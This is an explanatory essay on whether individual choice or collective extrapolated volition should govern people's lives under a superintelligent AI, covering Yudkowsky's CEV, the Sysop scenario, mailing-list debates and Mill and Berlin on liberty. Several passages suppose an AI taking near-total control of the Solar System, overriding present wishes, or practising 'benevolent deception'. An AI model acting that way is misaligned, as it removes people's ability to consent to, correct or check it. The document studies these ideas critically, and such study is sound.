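# Who decides a person's future under a powerful AI: individual self-determination or collective choice

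## Who could decide a person's future once an AI is powerful?

Self-determination is a person's authority to decide matters in their own life through their own present choices. Philosophers have long argued about where that authority stops and a community's begins. Since the early 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have debated a version of this question for an AI powerful enough to carry out almost any decision about how people live. The designers of such an AI have to give it some rule for whose wishes to act on. Proposals differ on whether each person should decide for themselves or everyone should decide together, and on whether the AI should follow what people want now or what they would want if they were better informed.

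### One refusal, four answers

Suppose Ruth, a healthy woman of seventy, refuses a treatment that would slow her ageing and let her live to 120. In a 2013 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, 56% of American adults said they would also refuse such a treatment, though 68% thought most other people would take it.

An AI that goes by Ruth's present choice leaves her untreated. It makes no difference why she refused or how much she knew.

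An AI that follows Ruth's extrapolated volition, meaning what she would want if she knew more, thought better and were more the person she wishes to be, has to find out why she refuses the treatment. She may be picturing decades in a nursing home. Pew deliberately kept its questions vague about how healthy a 120-year-old would be, so some of the 56% may have been refusing frailty rather than long life. If the treatment would keep Ruth fit, and she would accept it once she knew this, her extrapolated volition is to have it. But if she refuses because she thinks a life should end at about its usual length, learning that she would stay fit may not change her mind.

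The AI could also follow a vote, but someone would first have to decide what question to put on the ballot, and the result could depend on that choice. In the Pew survey, 51% of respondents thought much longer lives would be bad for society, but 79% thought the treatment should be open to everyone who wants it. A vote on the social effects might therefore lead to a ban, while a vote on access would leave Ruth free to decline the treatment and her neighbour free to accept it.

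Finally, the AI could act on what humanity as a whole would want if everyone were better informed. Nobody knows what that would be for life extension. Pew respondents who had heard at least a little about the subject split 46% to 47% on its value to society, while those who had heard nothing leaned against it by 56% to 38%. These were different people, so the gap doesn't show that learning about life extension changes people's minds. Informed humanity might agree to end ageing for everyone, including Ruth, or to leave the choice to each person.

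| | What people want now | What they would want if better informed |
|---|---|---|
| **The person decides** | *Present choice.* Ruth refuses, so the AI leaves her untreated. | *Individual extrapolated volition.* The AI treats Ruth if a better-informed Ruth would accept. |
| **Everyone decides** | *Present vote.* The majority bans the treatment, requires it or leaves it to Ruth. | *Group extrapolated volition.* The AI does what better-informed people would agree on, for Ruth as for the rest. |

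Moving from the left column to the right requires a method for correcting people's mistakes, and moving from the top row to the bottom requires a method for combining the wishes of people who disagree. Ruth already has wishes, even if they are confused, but a population has no wish of its own until someone chooses how to combine its members' wishes.

### Fred and the two boxes

The usual illustration in the AI literature of the difference between the columns comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on designing safe AI. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would want that box if he knew where the diamond was.

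Yudkowsky gives several accounts of what goes wrong if a helper simply hands Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed. He will predictably wish he had chosen otherwise, whereas he would be content with box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and A was only his guess at which box that was. He would also have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. These accounts agree in Fred's case, but they can conflict in Ruth's. If she is treated against her will, she might be glad of it at 110, but if she is left untreated, she may be dead at 85 and unable to regret her refusal. A test based on regret therefore favours treatment even before we consider what she would have chosen if she had known the facts.

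A helper who knows where the diamond is also has to choose how to act. The helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let him look. Either way, Fred still decides, but with more knowledge. The helper could let him take box A and learn to choose more carefully, which fully respects his choice, but he loses the diamond. Handing him box B overrides his request openly, so he can still protest. Yudkowsky's list also includes destroying box A with a flamethrower, which removes the option. The oddest method is to move the diamond secretly into box A. Fred then gets both the box he asked for and the diamond, and nobody has visibly overruled him, but he falsely believes that he guessed right.

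So a helper who knows Fred's volition knows where he should end up, but not which ways of getting him there are allowed. For Ruth, the possible methods range from a conversation with her doctor to a drug in the water supply.

The box example is also easy because anyone can see what Fred wants. For harder cases, Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

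- **Spread** is unpredictability in the extrapolated wish. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and the outcome turns on things nobody can compute, your volition about the banana is spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Given a banana, you would not want it; denied one, you would complain indignantly that you did.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your current self, the person you are now with your present beliefs and errors. Fred's wish for box B lies at a short distance, since he would agree as soon as someone explained. At medium distance he would need long education and argument before the wish looked obvious in retrospect. At long distance his present self would find it blankly incomprehensible.

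Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of meddling. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. Yudkowsky did not hold an AI to the same limit. Whether a better-informed self should ever overrule the current one is debated in a separate literature.

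### What CEV asks an AI to do

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for the bottom right of the table. Under it, the AI would act on what humanity would wish if people had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had done more of their growing up together.

Knowing more covers cases like Fred and the boxes. Thinking faster covers cases where a person has the facts but a poor plan, such as someone who builds an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana but would have found a simpler method with another week's thought. Being more the person one wishes to be is the most demanding of these corrections. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes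 that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation. Growing up together means that the AI would model people as they influence one another, rather than as each would decide alone.

The AI then looks for *coherence*: strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement to cancel it. This differs from majority rule because a firm, clear wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Where people's future decisions are unpredictable, the AI should keep the options open and wait for them to decide. A later page, LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023, gives the example that nearly everyone, however well informed,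 might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene over toppings. It is hard to say which case Ruth's treatment more closely resembles. It concerns her own body, which makes it seem like the choice of toppings, but many people think the length of human life is everybody's business.

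Within weeks of the proposal, Yudkowsky (2004) clarified in *Re: Collective Volition*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, that the AI should work out what extrapolated humankind would *decide*. What humankind would *want* is only a special case of this. The AI should treat its own decision-making, including decisions about its own code, as an approximation of humanity's, because human decisions do not reduce to a list of preferences that a machine could satisfy.

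That last clause leads to the idea of an *initial dynamic*, the first decision procedure the AI runs, which may replace itself with another. A dynamic is a procedure that takes in knowledge about people and the world and returns an interpretation of what those people want. In an individual dynamic, each person's volition governs their own life; in a collective dynamic, everyone's volitions together produce one decision for all. Yudkowsky proposed CEV as a collective initial dynamic whose output could be a different superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution, an individual dynamic or no AI at all. He started from the group partly because he thought a collective procedure could give power to individuals, but an individual one could never return it to the group. A process that begins at the bottom right of the table might therefore end in the top row. Someone who objects to CEV on Ruth's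 behalf has to say whether they object to its starting point or to a possible outcome.

He guessed and hoped that humanity's volition would choose a small set of universal background rules, which would work like laws of nature, and would not try to optimise each life in detail. His example of a rule now in force is that people age, weaken and die, and he wanted the opposite. Under such a change, nobody would force Ruth to go to a clinic, but she also couldn't keep ageing by refusing treatment, because there would be no treatment to refuse. She could keep ageing only if the new rule let people opt out.

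Writers still use CEV as a reference point, often to explain where they disagree with it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as an early attempt to look past people's confused and self-destructive current wishes, but drops the assumption that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so an AI that concluded idealised humanity endorses some benevolent deception would deceive. The helper who secretly moves Fred's diamond is a small example of such deception. Volition alone rules it out only if the extrapolated Fred objects to such tricks.

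### What power changes

Communities have long disapproved of choices like Ruth's refusal or her neighbour's acceptance. But much of what protects dissenters today is the work it takes to enforce rules. A state has to find the clinics that keep offering a banned treatment, or the people who stay at home when a treatment is required.

A sufficiently powerful AI could enforce a rule everywhere with very little effort. Thomas Cederborg illustrates the danger in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if the other 49% suffered. A human majority that cares so little would drop the idea, since persecution on that scale risks civil war. An AI built to enact whatever option beats every other in a head-to-head vote would carry it out. A bloc that agrees about everything is artificial, and the example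 is a stronger objection to one family of voting rules than to group decisions in general. But it shows how a powerful AI could make a faint preference about other people dangerous by removing the difficulty and risk of acting on it.

An AI that forecasts people well can act before anyone has chosen. Yudkowsky meant this as a safeguard: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." But the AI might then settle the question of Ruth's treatment before she has heard of it, based on a forecast of her answer or of humanity's. She would have no chance to say no, and no easy way to show that the forecast was wrong.

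People who dislike a law can move abroad, break it quietly or wait for the next election. None of this would help a person against an AI's rule that applied everywhere people live and could not be broken or repealed. Cederborg concludes that what matters most to an ordinary person is the AI's goals for her, and that she has no meaningful influence over them if the AI takes its goals from billions of people. She does have some influence if her wishes are counted with everyone else's, but only a share of one in several billion in a decision about her own life.

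### Being left alone and being helped

The claim that Ruth should decide her own future contains two different demands. One is a right against interference, which means that others must not force treatment on her or ban what she has chosen. *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle* holds that personal autonomy gives each person a domain of choice that includes marriage, religion, speech and occupation, even where the choice affects others. A rejected suitor, for example, may suffer a great deal but still has no vote. Duties of justice limit the domain, but within it a person need not consult those whom the choice hurts.

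The other demand is a claim to help in getting what one wants. Ruth's neighbour, who would like to live to 120 but cannot afford it, gains little from being left alone. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents expected that only the wealthy would get life-extending treatment. Claims to help also compete with one another, which rights against interference mostly do not. An AI can leave billions of people alone at once, but it cannot give each of them the same galaxy. It therefore needs a rule for dividing things up, and choosing that rule involves the group again.

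If an AI could end ageing tomorrow, it would be harder to distinguish letting people decide from deciding for them, because by doing nothing the AI would in effect choose that everyone keeps ageing. But there would still be a difference between offering treatment to those who ask, which lets Ruth refuse it, and ending ageing for everyone, which does not.

Extrapolation is most naturally used to help someone. LessWrong's page explains it through a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. To help, the person at the refrigerator has to work out what the friend really wants. Someone who leaves the friend alone doesn't need to know. The story of Fred's box also involves a request, and it is a good argument for interpreting requests by their purpose. But Ruth asked for nothing, so it takes a further argument to extend this to her refusal.

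## How did early Friendly AI proposals treat individual freedom?

The AI proposed in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) would have respected Ruth's refusal and given her neighbour the treatment. The book-length proposal was an early design for a safe superintelligence whose behaviour people would recognise as benevolent. Yudkowsky adopted *volition-based Friendliness* as a working account of what such an AI should do. The AI must not cause anyone pain, death or alteration against their will, and it should try to intervene when it sees these happening. It should also try to fulfil people's requests.

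In 2001, "volition" mostly meant what a person wills or agrees to. "Consent - volition - is everything," Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list that March. The early scheme therefore sits close to the top left of the table, where the person decides by present choice. By 2004, a person's volition could differ from what they asked for. Fred asked for box A, but his volition was box B.

Yudkowsky liked this account partly because the AI would not have to resolve some very old arguments. Nobody has to settle whether life is better than death if each person can decide for themselves. Nobody may interfere with someone who chooses life or, "in all probability", with someone who chooses death. Death would then be bad only because, and only when, someone doesn't want to die. He was tentative about this, writing that individual volition "may even be" the only thing that matters, and he wanted an AI that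 could handle any moral question a human could.

Yudkowsky took a hard case from *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people are minds running on computers. Nobody in the novel can alter a citizen's mind without consent, so a citizen who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of subjective years, too damaged to authorise help or choose death. Yudkowsky reprinted the passage with bracketed questions, asking whether the citizens had seen this coming and whether they had authorised help in advance. Advance permission would solve the problem only for people who thought to give it, and it would let an earlier self bind a later one.

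### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky expected one self-improving AI to become superintelligent very quickly and to hold nearly absolute physical power, whether or not it used that power. Some critics thought a truly friendly AI would refuse such power. He replied that they were confusing physical power with social power, the kind a dictator exercises. He argued that people protect their freedom by making sure nobody can interfere with them, because humans evolved to abuse power. An AI without that tendency, in his view, could have unlimited power and never use it in a way anyone would find obnoxious.

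This reply removes only one danger. An AI can do terrible things without any love of power. In one example Yudkowsky discusses, an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the Solar System into computers and kills everyone in the process. He thought good design could prevent this, but if the design failed, Ruth would have no way to resist.

He then suggested that a friendly superintelligence would probably develop nanotechnology by the fastest route available, and then build a *Sysop* (short for "system operator") or turn itself into one. A Sysop is a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and later in all of human space. It would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines, then offer everyone alive a choice. They could upload, which means moving their mind onto a computer, and take an equal share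 of the Solar System, or they could stay on Earth, either permanently or while they thought about it.

People can choose whether to upload, but only after the Sysop is running and its machines have reached them. Nobody asks them whether they want a Sysop.

Under this generous offer, each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2001 would own a six-billionth of the Solar System. That share has about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, though nearly all of it would be hydrogen and helium in the Sun. Money would make no difference, since a superintelligence with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own". That would answer the fear, common in Pew's survey, that only the wealthy would benefit.

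People who stayed behind would keep their rights. Yudkowsky suggested that it would be fair to let them inherit the Earth if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. The Earth is about three millionths of that mass, so some 18,000 people would be enough. Under this rule, a tonne of the Earth counts the same as a tonne of the Sun, although many of those who left might care much more about the Earth. Yudkowsky did not expect individual choice alone to settle the planet's future. In his March 2001 message, he imagined that people's "massed volitions" might produce a compromise there.

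Uploaded people could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but they would control it through the Sysop, much as a program uses a computer's hardware through the operating system. Someone who hated interference might never notice the Sysop unless he tried something it prohibited, such as turning his matter into a laser aimed at someone else's house. He would then get an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would not need to punish him, because firing the laser would be as impossible as breaking the law of gravity. It would also refuse requests to kill someone, to use more than one's share of resources, or to upload or upgrade a person against their will.

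### Copying oneself into poverty

Equal shares become a problem once people can copy themselves. Suppose the Sysop redivided the Solar System each time a new person came into existence, and one man made six billion copies of himself. He and his copies would own half of everything, and everyone else's share would fall by half. If others responded the same way, humanity could reduce itself to poverty within seconds.

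In a footnote, Yudkowsky proposed two rules to prevent this. The Sysop would divide the available matter once, among the people alive at the start, and track ownership from then on. And nobody could create a new citizen without giving them at least a *Minimum Living Space*, meaning enough matter, energy and computing power to live on. One possible standard he suggested was enough computing power for the newcomer to think at full speed and keep forming memories until the end of the universe, or at least until mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri. A man whose share contained a thousand such allotments could create 999 people and keep one allotment for himself, without reducing his neighbours' shares.

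Yudkowsky offered these rules only to show that the problem has a solution, and he thought there might be enough new computing power to make them unnecessary. But he remarked that he had to look at "humanity-as-a-whole" to find them. The rules also favour people alive on the day of the division, who receive a share simply for being alive then. A child born a century later would start with the minimum plus whatever their creator chose to add.

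### Why one Sysop and not many?

A person who dislikes a common operating system might prefer a Solar System of independent societies, each run by its own AI under its own rules. Egan's novel describes something like this and calls each society a *polis*. Yudkowsky gave two arguments against this arrangement.

He compared the arrival of new AIs to turning over a deck of cards. Most may be good, and a few may care only about their own corner of the universe, but anyone who keeps turning cards will eventually reach the ace of spades, an AI bent on conquest. If each new AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 63% after a hundred AIs and over 99% after five hundred. The aggressor would then conquer everyone who was not already protected by strong enough defences.

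Perfect defences would prevent conquest, but Yudkowsky thought the result would be even worse. A ruler could build what he called a "hell polis" and create trillions of conscious beings in order to torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. Freedom to choose one's society wouldn't protect the victims, because they would be created inside the polis and unable to leave.

Both arguments assume that either attack or defence wins completely. In a middle case, a polis could hold off any single attacker but not an alliance of its neighbours. The neighbours could then inspect new AIs before they became dangerous and break open any hell polis they found. But they would have to agree on what counts as aggression or torture and enforce that definition on societies that had not agreed to it, so they too would have a common rule. Later schemes that give each person a separate domain face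 the same difficulty.

Preventing torture may require one AI to watch all matter, though it does not obviously require that AI to run all of it. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence even among people who had stayed on Earth to avoid such technology, in case one of them used a home computer to build an AI capable of suffering. A scheme that began by leaving everyone alone would therefore keep everyone under observation, although the Sysop would act only to protect somebody.

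### The objection from liberty

Some readers of the mailing list thought the Sysop would take away too much freedom. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, complained that after his own machines had turned his own matter into a computer, the Sysop would restrict what he could do with it. He would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage, though he thought either was better than the present, which he called a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

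In the same exchange, Jim Fehlinger quoted Yudkowsky's standing challenge to such critics, which was to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do but that a Sysop would not allow. Full control of one's machines was too abstract to count. The challenge is a good test of whether a critic secretly wants to hurt someone, but it doesn't answer Worley, whose complaint was about who has the last word. Even if a Sysop never refused a request, people would still need its permission.

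Justin Corwin wanted to simulate some human-level minds for a game theory experiment that would hurt most of them, then delete them to get his matter back. Yudkowsky asked how Corwin would like to discover that he was a model in someone's imagination and so had no rights. Corwin could run the simulation only in a form too coarse to contain a person, because owning matter does not mean owning the minds made from it.

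This rule needs a definition of a mind that binds everyone, and someone has to set it before individual choice can govern anything. Robert Bradbury predicted that people would respond by building things that looked, walked and talked like conscious beings but fell just outside the official definition. Yudkowsky was content with that, because he thought anyone who wants to create a conscious being should have to create a full citizen. But owners can't each draw the line between the two for themselves, because an owner could then draw it so that his victims didn't count as conscious.

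Someone also has to decide what counts as consent. Bradbury imagined making a conscious girlfriend designed to take herself apart after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky answered, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure." He thought the case looked evil but might turn out to be acceptable. The woman does consent, in a sense, but only because her maker built her that way, so a rule of asking the person first gives the wrong answer when the one asking also designed her to agree.

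Corwin also asked why he couldn't just leave. Yudkowsky replied that Corwin would have to build his starship from matter in the Solar System, all of which would be "SysopMatter", and that tools made from it would make more of it wherever he went. Corwin wouldn't notice any of this unless he wanted to or tried to torture somebody. People could therefore move as far away from one another as they liked, but the rule would still apply to them.

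Another dispute, in May 2002, was about whether the Sysop would control people's desires as well as their actions. Eugen Leitl, who called the Sysop's clients its "serfs", distinguished a limit that stops you from poking out your neighbour's eye from one that stops you from ever wanting to. A reply rejected the second kind of limit as "pure evil and grossly unnecessary". On that view, the Sysop would block only the act and leave people's desires alone, however nasty.

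### A prediction, not an axiom

Yudkowsky proposed building a friendly AI, not a Sysop, and predicted that the AI would choose to become one. In his design's terms, the Sysop was a *subgoal*, something worth having only for its expected results. If someone showed that aggressors and hell polises would never arise, or that a Sysop would not stop them, he would lose his reason for expecting one. He reasoned the same way when Fehlinger worried that a Sysop might go wrong over eternity. He replied that in a catastrophe great enough to break the arrangement, the AI would stop being a Sysop, and people could leave without one. Torture might then return, but by assumption the alternative was extinction.

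An objection to the Sysop is therefore not necessarily an objection to volition-based Friendliness. Yudkowsky listed several claims that would lead a friendly AI to favour many independent civilisations, including that no single entity can be trusted with power and that relying on a single arrangement is unsafe. He called all the claims factual, which is arguably right for those two. But the list also includes the claim that imposing any one underlying rule on everybody is morally unacceptable, which no experiment could settle.

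Another item on the list was that people who hate Sysops might suffer more total frustration than the victims in hell polises. To check this, the AI would have to add up each group's frustration and compare the totals. Worley's wish to be free of the Sysop would be counted alongside the wishes of the tortured, and it could be outweighed. Even the decision to adopt a scheme based on individual consent would then depend on a calculation about the group.

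### It should not matter who the programmers are

The programmers of a powerful AI would have extraordinary influence over everyone else's future. When Yudkowsky addressed the question of who he was to define friendliness in 2001, he answered, "Absolutely nobody!" He called fulfilling requests and relieving unwanted pain interim results, and looked for something deeper that did not depend on any programmer's opinions.

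One early proposal divided a human mind into three layers: the machinery that nearly all humans share, the abilities and strengths of feeling that vary along a bell curve, and the individual's beliefs and personality. Under this proposal, the AI would base its morality on the first two layers and ignore the programmer's personality. It would do this by combining the shared machinery of all humans. Selfishness would largely cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours someone different, while altruism would add up.

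A majority of this combined humanity would settle disputes about basic fairness. In Yudkowsky's example, two children have a candy bar. The girl wants to split it equally and the boy wants all of it, and giving him three-quarters as a compromise would be unfair. Likewise, if 95% of humanity thinks equal division is fair, the AI can ignore the 5% who each think they should have the entire Solar System. This is an easy case because those 5% also disagree with one another. A minority united by a religion would not have this internal disagreement. Still, the example shows that the individualist scheme of 2001 already relied on a collective procedure.

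In June 2002 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a message to the SL4 list. He explained that his moral outlook had earlier rested on life, truth and joy. He had then asked whether people could legitimately disagree about the value of these things, and concluded that they could, because he knew of no objective morality that would settle the matter. If someone says "I want to die", he now held, that person's opinion overrides the value Yudkowsky sees in life. Freedom had become his central good, and his own love of life was one of the things he was free to have.

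Yet in the same message he was "leaning slightly away" from an AI that values only freedom. He valued life, truth, joy and freedom, and had reasoned his way to putting freedom first. He doubited that a philosophy could hold together in an AI that was given this conclusion without the reasoning behind it. He now preferred an AI that respected freedom but had its own idea of what is good, so that it could think Ruth was making a mistake and still leave her alone.

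That preference made the programmers' influence more worrying, because the AI's further values had to come from somewhere. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why they should not come from the people who happened to build it. The AI's effects might last forever, so a small flaw in a programmer's character could do permanent harm to the world. The programmers were also acting on behalf of humanity, so if the AI's morals resembled theirs in particular, they would be stealing a future that belonged to everyone. He therefore proposed a "Law of Programmer Symmetry", under which a team should follow only a strategy it would be comfortable seeing a different team follow.

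He considered taking the AI's further values from a majority vote, but leaned towards giving it a "typical" morality, chosen from among the best ones regardless of the programmers' own moral positions. He suspected that a consistent moral philosophy had to come from an individual mind rather than a group, so in 2002 he wanted the AI to be an independent moral philosopher.

By 2004 Yudkowsky had stopped taking individual freedom as his working assumption, but he still held that the team building the AI may not build in its own morality. That rule also excludes the team's own belief that freedom comes first, or that the Solar System should be divided into equal shares, however attractive these ideas are. In *Update to Friendly AI theory*, Yudkowsky (2004) announced a new version of his theory, in which the AI would start from the extrapolated wishes of humanity and individual freedom would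 be one possible result.

The symmetry rule does not require this change. A rule that lets each person govern their own life can also work the same way whoever programs it, and Worley could say he would be happy for any team in the world to adopt it. But somebody would still have to decide how large the shares are, which beings count as people and what counts as harming them, and under the symmetry rule the programmers could not settle those questions by their own preferences.

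## Should a person's present choice yield to what they would want if better informed?

A fair division of the Solar System would still leave people free to make mistakes within their own shares. Ruth might refuse the treatment because she misunderstands it, and an AI might know this. Philosophers were debating whether anyone may overrule a person in her position long before anyone proposed building such an AI.

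### Mill's case for leaving the choice to Ruth

John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that an adult of ordinary understanding should be completely free in conduct that affects only herself, as long as she bears the consequences. Others may advise her, argue with her and press unwelcome facts on her, but she is "the final judge".

Mill argued, in part, that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Society has to rely on general rules about what is good for people, and these may be false or, even if true, may not fit the person in question. A doctor may know that most seventy-year-olds would enjoy another fifty healthy years without knowing whether Ruth would. Mill added that nobody else has as much at stake in a person's life as that person does.

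This argument gets weaker as the adviser gets better. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that might have a complete readout of a person's brain. It could study Ruth herself instead of relying on general rules about seventy-year-olds. Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in private life was that the public usually interferes wrongly and in the wrong place, and a good enough AI might rarely do that. But Ruth couldn't check the AI's reading of her mind, and an AI that had misread her might sound just as sure as one that had read her correctly.

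Mill's other argument applies even if someone else knows more than the person choosing. In *On Liberty* he compares people's mental and moral powers to muscles, which grow only with use. Choosing for themselves gives people practice in observing, judging and sticking to a decision, which following custom does not. He concedes that others might guide a person safely along a good path without any of this, but asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" An AI that always handed Fred the right box would save him from disappointment, but he would never learn to choose carefully.

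Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging her life is the right one for her because it is hers, whether or not a better plan exists in the abstract. He compared lives to boots, which fit only if they are made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. The comparison supports his case less than he supposed, because a skilled bootmaker who measures a customer's feet will often find a better fit than a customer who guesses his own size.

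In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin complained that Mill had conflated the idea that coercion is bad in itself with the idea that people should become truth-seeking and independent, which Mill thought they could do only in freedom. Berlin replied that strict communities, such as the Calvinists of Scotland, have also produced many independent people. The argument that freedom builds character can even count against Ruth's refusal, because treatment would give her fifty more years to practice choosing. If treating her by force is wrong, the better reason is that it wrongs her, whatever it does to her character.

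Mill's rule also requires a way to tell which conduct affects only oneself. He admitted that people who harm themselves usually distress their families, but he didn't think this justified interference. He thought society may step in when someone breaks a definite obligation to a particular person. He wrote that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. So the sorrow of Ruth's grandchildren would not give them a say over her treatment. They might have a better case if she had promised to care for a disabled son for as long as he lived.

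### Berlin and the "real" self

Berlin separated two questions about freedom. *Negative* liberty is about how much a person can do without others interfering. *Positive* liberty is about who or what controls the person, and people have it to the extent that they are their own masters. An addict whom nobody obstructs has plenty of negative liberty but perhaps very little positive liberty.

The idea of positive liberty, or being one's own master, encourages people to split the self into a "real" self, which is rational and has considered aims, and an everyday self, which has fears and moods and has just refused the doctor's advice. Anyone who claims to know what the real Ruth wants can then overrule the actual Ruth and say they are setting her free. Berlin thought that people had used the idea this way throughout history to control and repress others. In his account, quoted in TheCollector's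 *Isaiah Berlin’s Two Concepts of Liberty*, this reasoning ends with the better educated and more rational being entitled to use "compulsion to rationalise the irrational section of society".

Berlin accepted that people can sometimes be too blind to see their own good, and that forcing them might then benefit them. He objected to the claim that, because the result is good for them, they have really chosen it and nobody has forced them. "Everything is what it is," he wrote, and giving up some liberty for something else may be worthwhile, but it does not produce more liberty. If an AI treats Ruth against her will, she gains years of life but loses some freedom, and calling the treatment her volition hides that loss.

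Extrapolated volition closely resembles Berlin's real self, but the thinkers Berlin criticized usually thought they knew in advance what the real self wanted, because they believed that all rational people would agree with them. An AI that actually extrapolates Ruth's wishes from her own mind could reach an answer that its designers dislike. This protects her only if the AI extrapolates properly and the designers can't quietly adjust the process until they like the result.

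Berlin's account of coercion also applies to Yudkowsky's hope for background rules that would work like laws of nature. A man who can't jump ten feet into the air does not lack liberty, because no one is stopping him. For Berlin, oppression depends on the part that other people play in frustrating a person's wishes, "directly or indirectly, with or without the intention of doing so". If an AI ended ageing everywhere, Ruth might find her inability to grow old as impersonal as gravity, but people would have built the AI, so by his test the rule would restrict her liberty.

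### Mistakes, regret and desires one disowns

Mill himself allowed one case in which others may act on what a person would want if he knew the facts. In *On Liberty*, an officer sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the officer may seize him and turn him back. Mill saw no real loss of liberty in this, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the water. The example of Fred's two boxes, published 145 years later, uses the same reasoning.

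Mill strictly limited when others may stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is only risky, they may warn him but not stop him, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. He made exceptions for children, the delirious and people too agitated or absorbed to reflect. Similarly, Mill thought the law may require a warning label on poison, since a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the bottle contains poison, but should not make every buyer get a doctor's certificate.

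Ruth's situation meets few of these conditions. She is calm and competent, and there is plenty of time to talk to her. If she has confused a longer life with a longer decline, someone can tell her so. The bridge case supports overruling people only when it is impossible to tell them about their mistake, and an AI that can talk to everyone at once will rarely face that problem.

It also matters whether her mistake is about means or ends. Berlin observed at the start of his lecture that where people agree about ends, only questions of means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those. The man on the bridge wants to reach the other side alive, and Fred wants the diamond, so both are mistaken only about means. Ruth's fear of the nursing home also concerns means, but a belief about how long a life should last concerns ends.

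A person may know all the facts about a tattoo or a marriage and still make a choice she will predictably regret in ten years. Her future self will have to live with the result, which is a good reason to give that self some say. Yudkowsky wrote that a person's immediate decision, even a whim, counts for something in the extrapolation, but that it may lose if the future self "would predictably shriek in horror".

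But an intervention can make people approve of it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a pill that makes people think murder is right. Murder would still be wrong, even though everyone who had taken the pill would approve of it. Suppose the life-extending drug also made people delighted with whatever age they had reached. Ruth would thank the AI at 110 whether or not the extra years had been good for her. Her later approval is good evidence only if she came to it through changes she would count as learning.

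The remaining argument for the extrapolated self starts from desires that people disown. Arbital describes a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes his motives are kind. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would drop the campaign. It seems reasonable to exclude the bitterness from what he really wants, since he would be embarrassed to discover it.

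People can also disown the better part of themselves. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and is ashamed of the sympathy that stops him. He wishes he were the kind of boy who would hand Jim over. An AI that removed Huck's unwanted sympathy before correcting his beliefs about slavery would get a terrible answer. If it corrected his beliefs first and then asked which feelings he wanted to keep, it would probably get a good one. The order of the corrections therefore matters. According to Arbital, it is an open question which parts of the self should control the others. Ruth might be ashamed of fearing death, or of wanting more than her share of years, and these two kinds of shame would support opposite choices.

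### Good for Ruth, and permissible to do to her

Arbital traces extrapolated volition to *ideal-adviser theories* of a person's good, such as the philosopher Peter Railton's. The general idea, as the philosopher Dale Dorsey summarises it, is that what is good for a person depends on what they would desire with full information or full experience, not on what they desire now.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed and clear-thinking Lonnie would want him to drink water or another clear liquid, so on Railton's account that is what is good for him. The informed Lonnie advises the actual one by saying what he would want if he were about to return to Lonnie's position, with Lonnie's body and ignorance. This condition matters because a fully informed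 person has different needs. For example, someone who knew where everything was would have no use for a map, but would want his uninformed self to have one.

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati later doubted that anyone could be such an adviser. To compare all the lives open to Ruth, the adviser would need to know what each one is like to live. Remembering other lives can make this impossible. For example, a woman brought up in a closed religious community may be deeply content partly because she has never lived otherwise, and an adviser who remembers other lives can't feel that contentment. Making the adviser forget each life before trying the next would solve this, but the adviser would then have to compare lives she no longer remembers.

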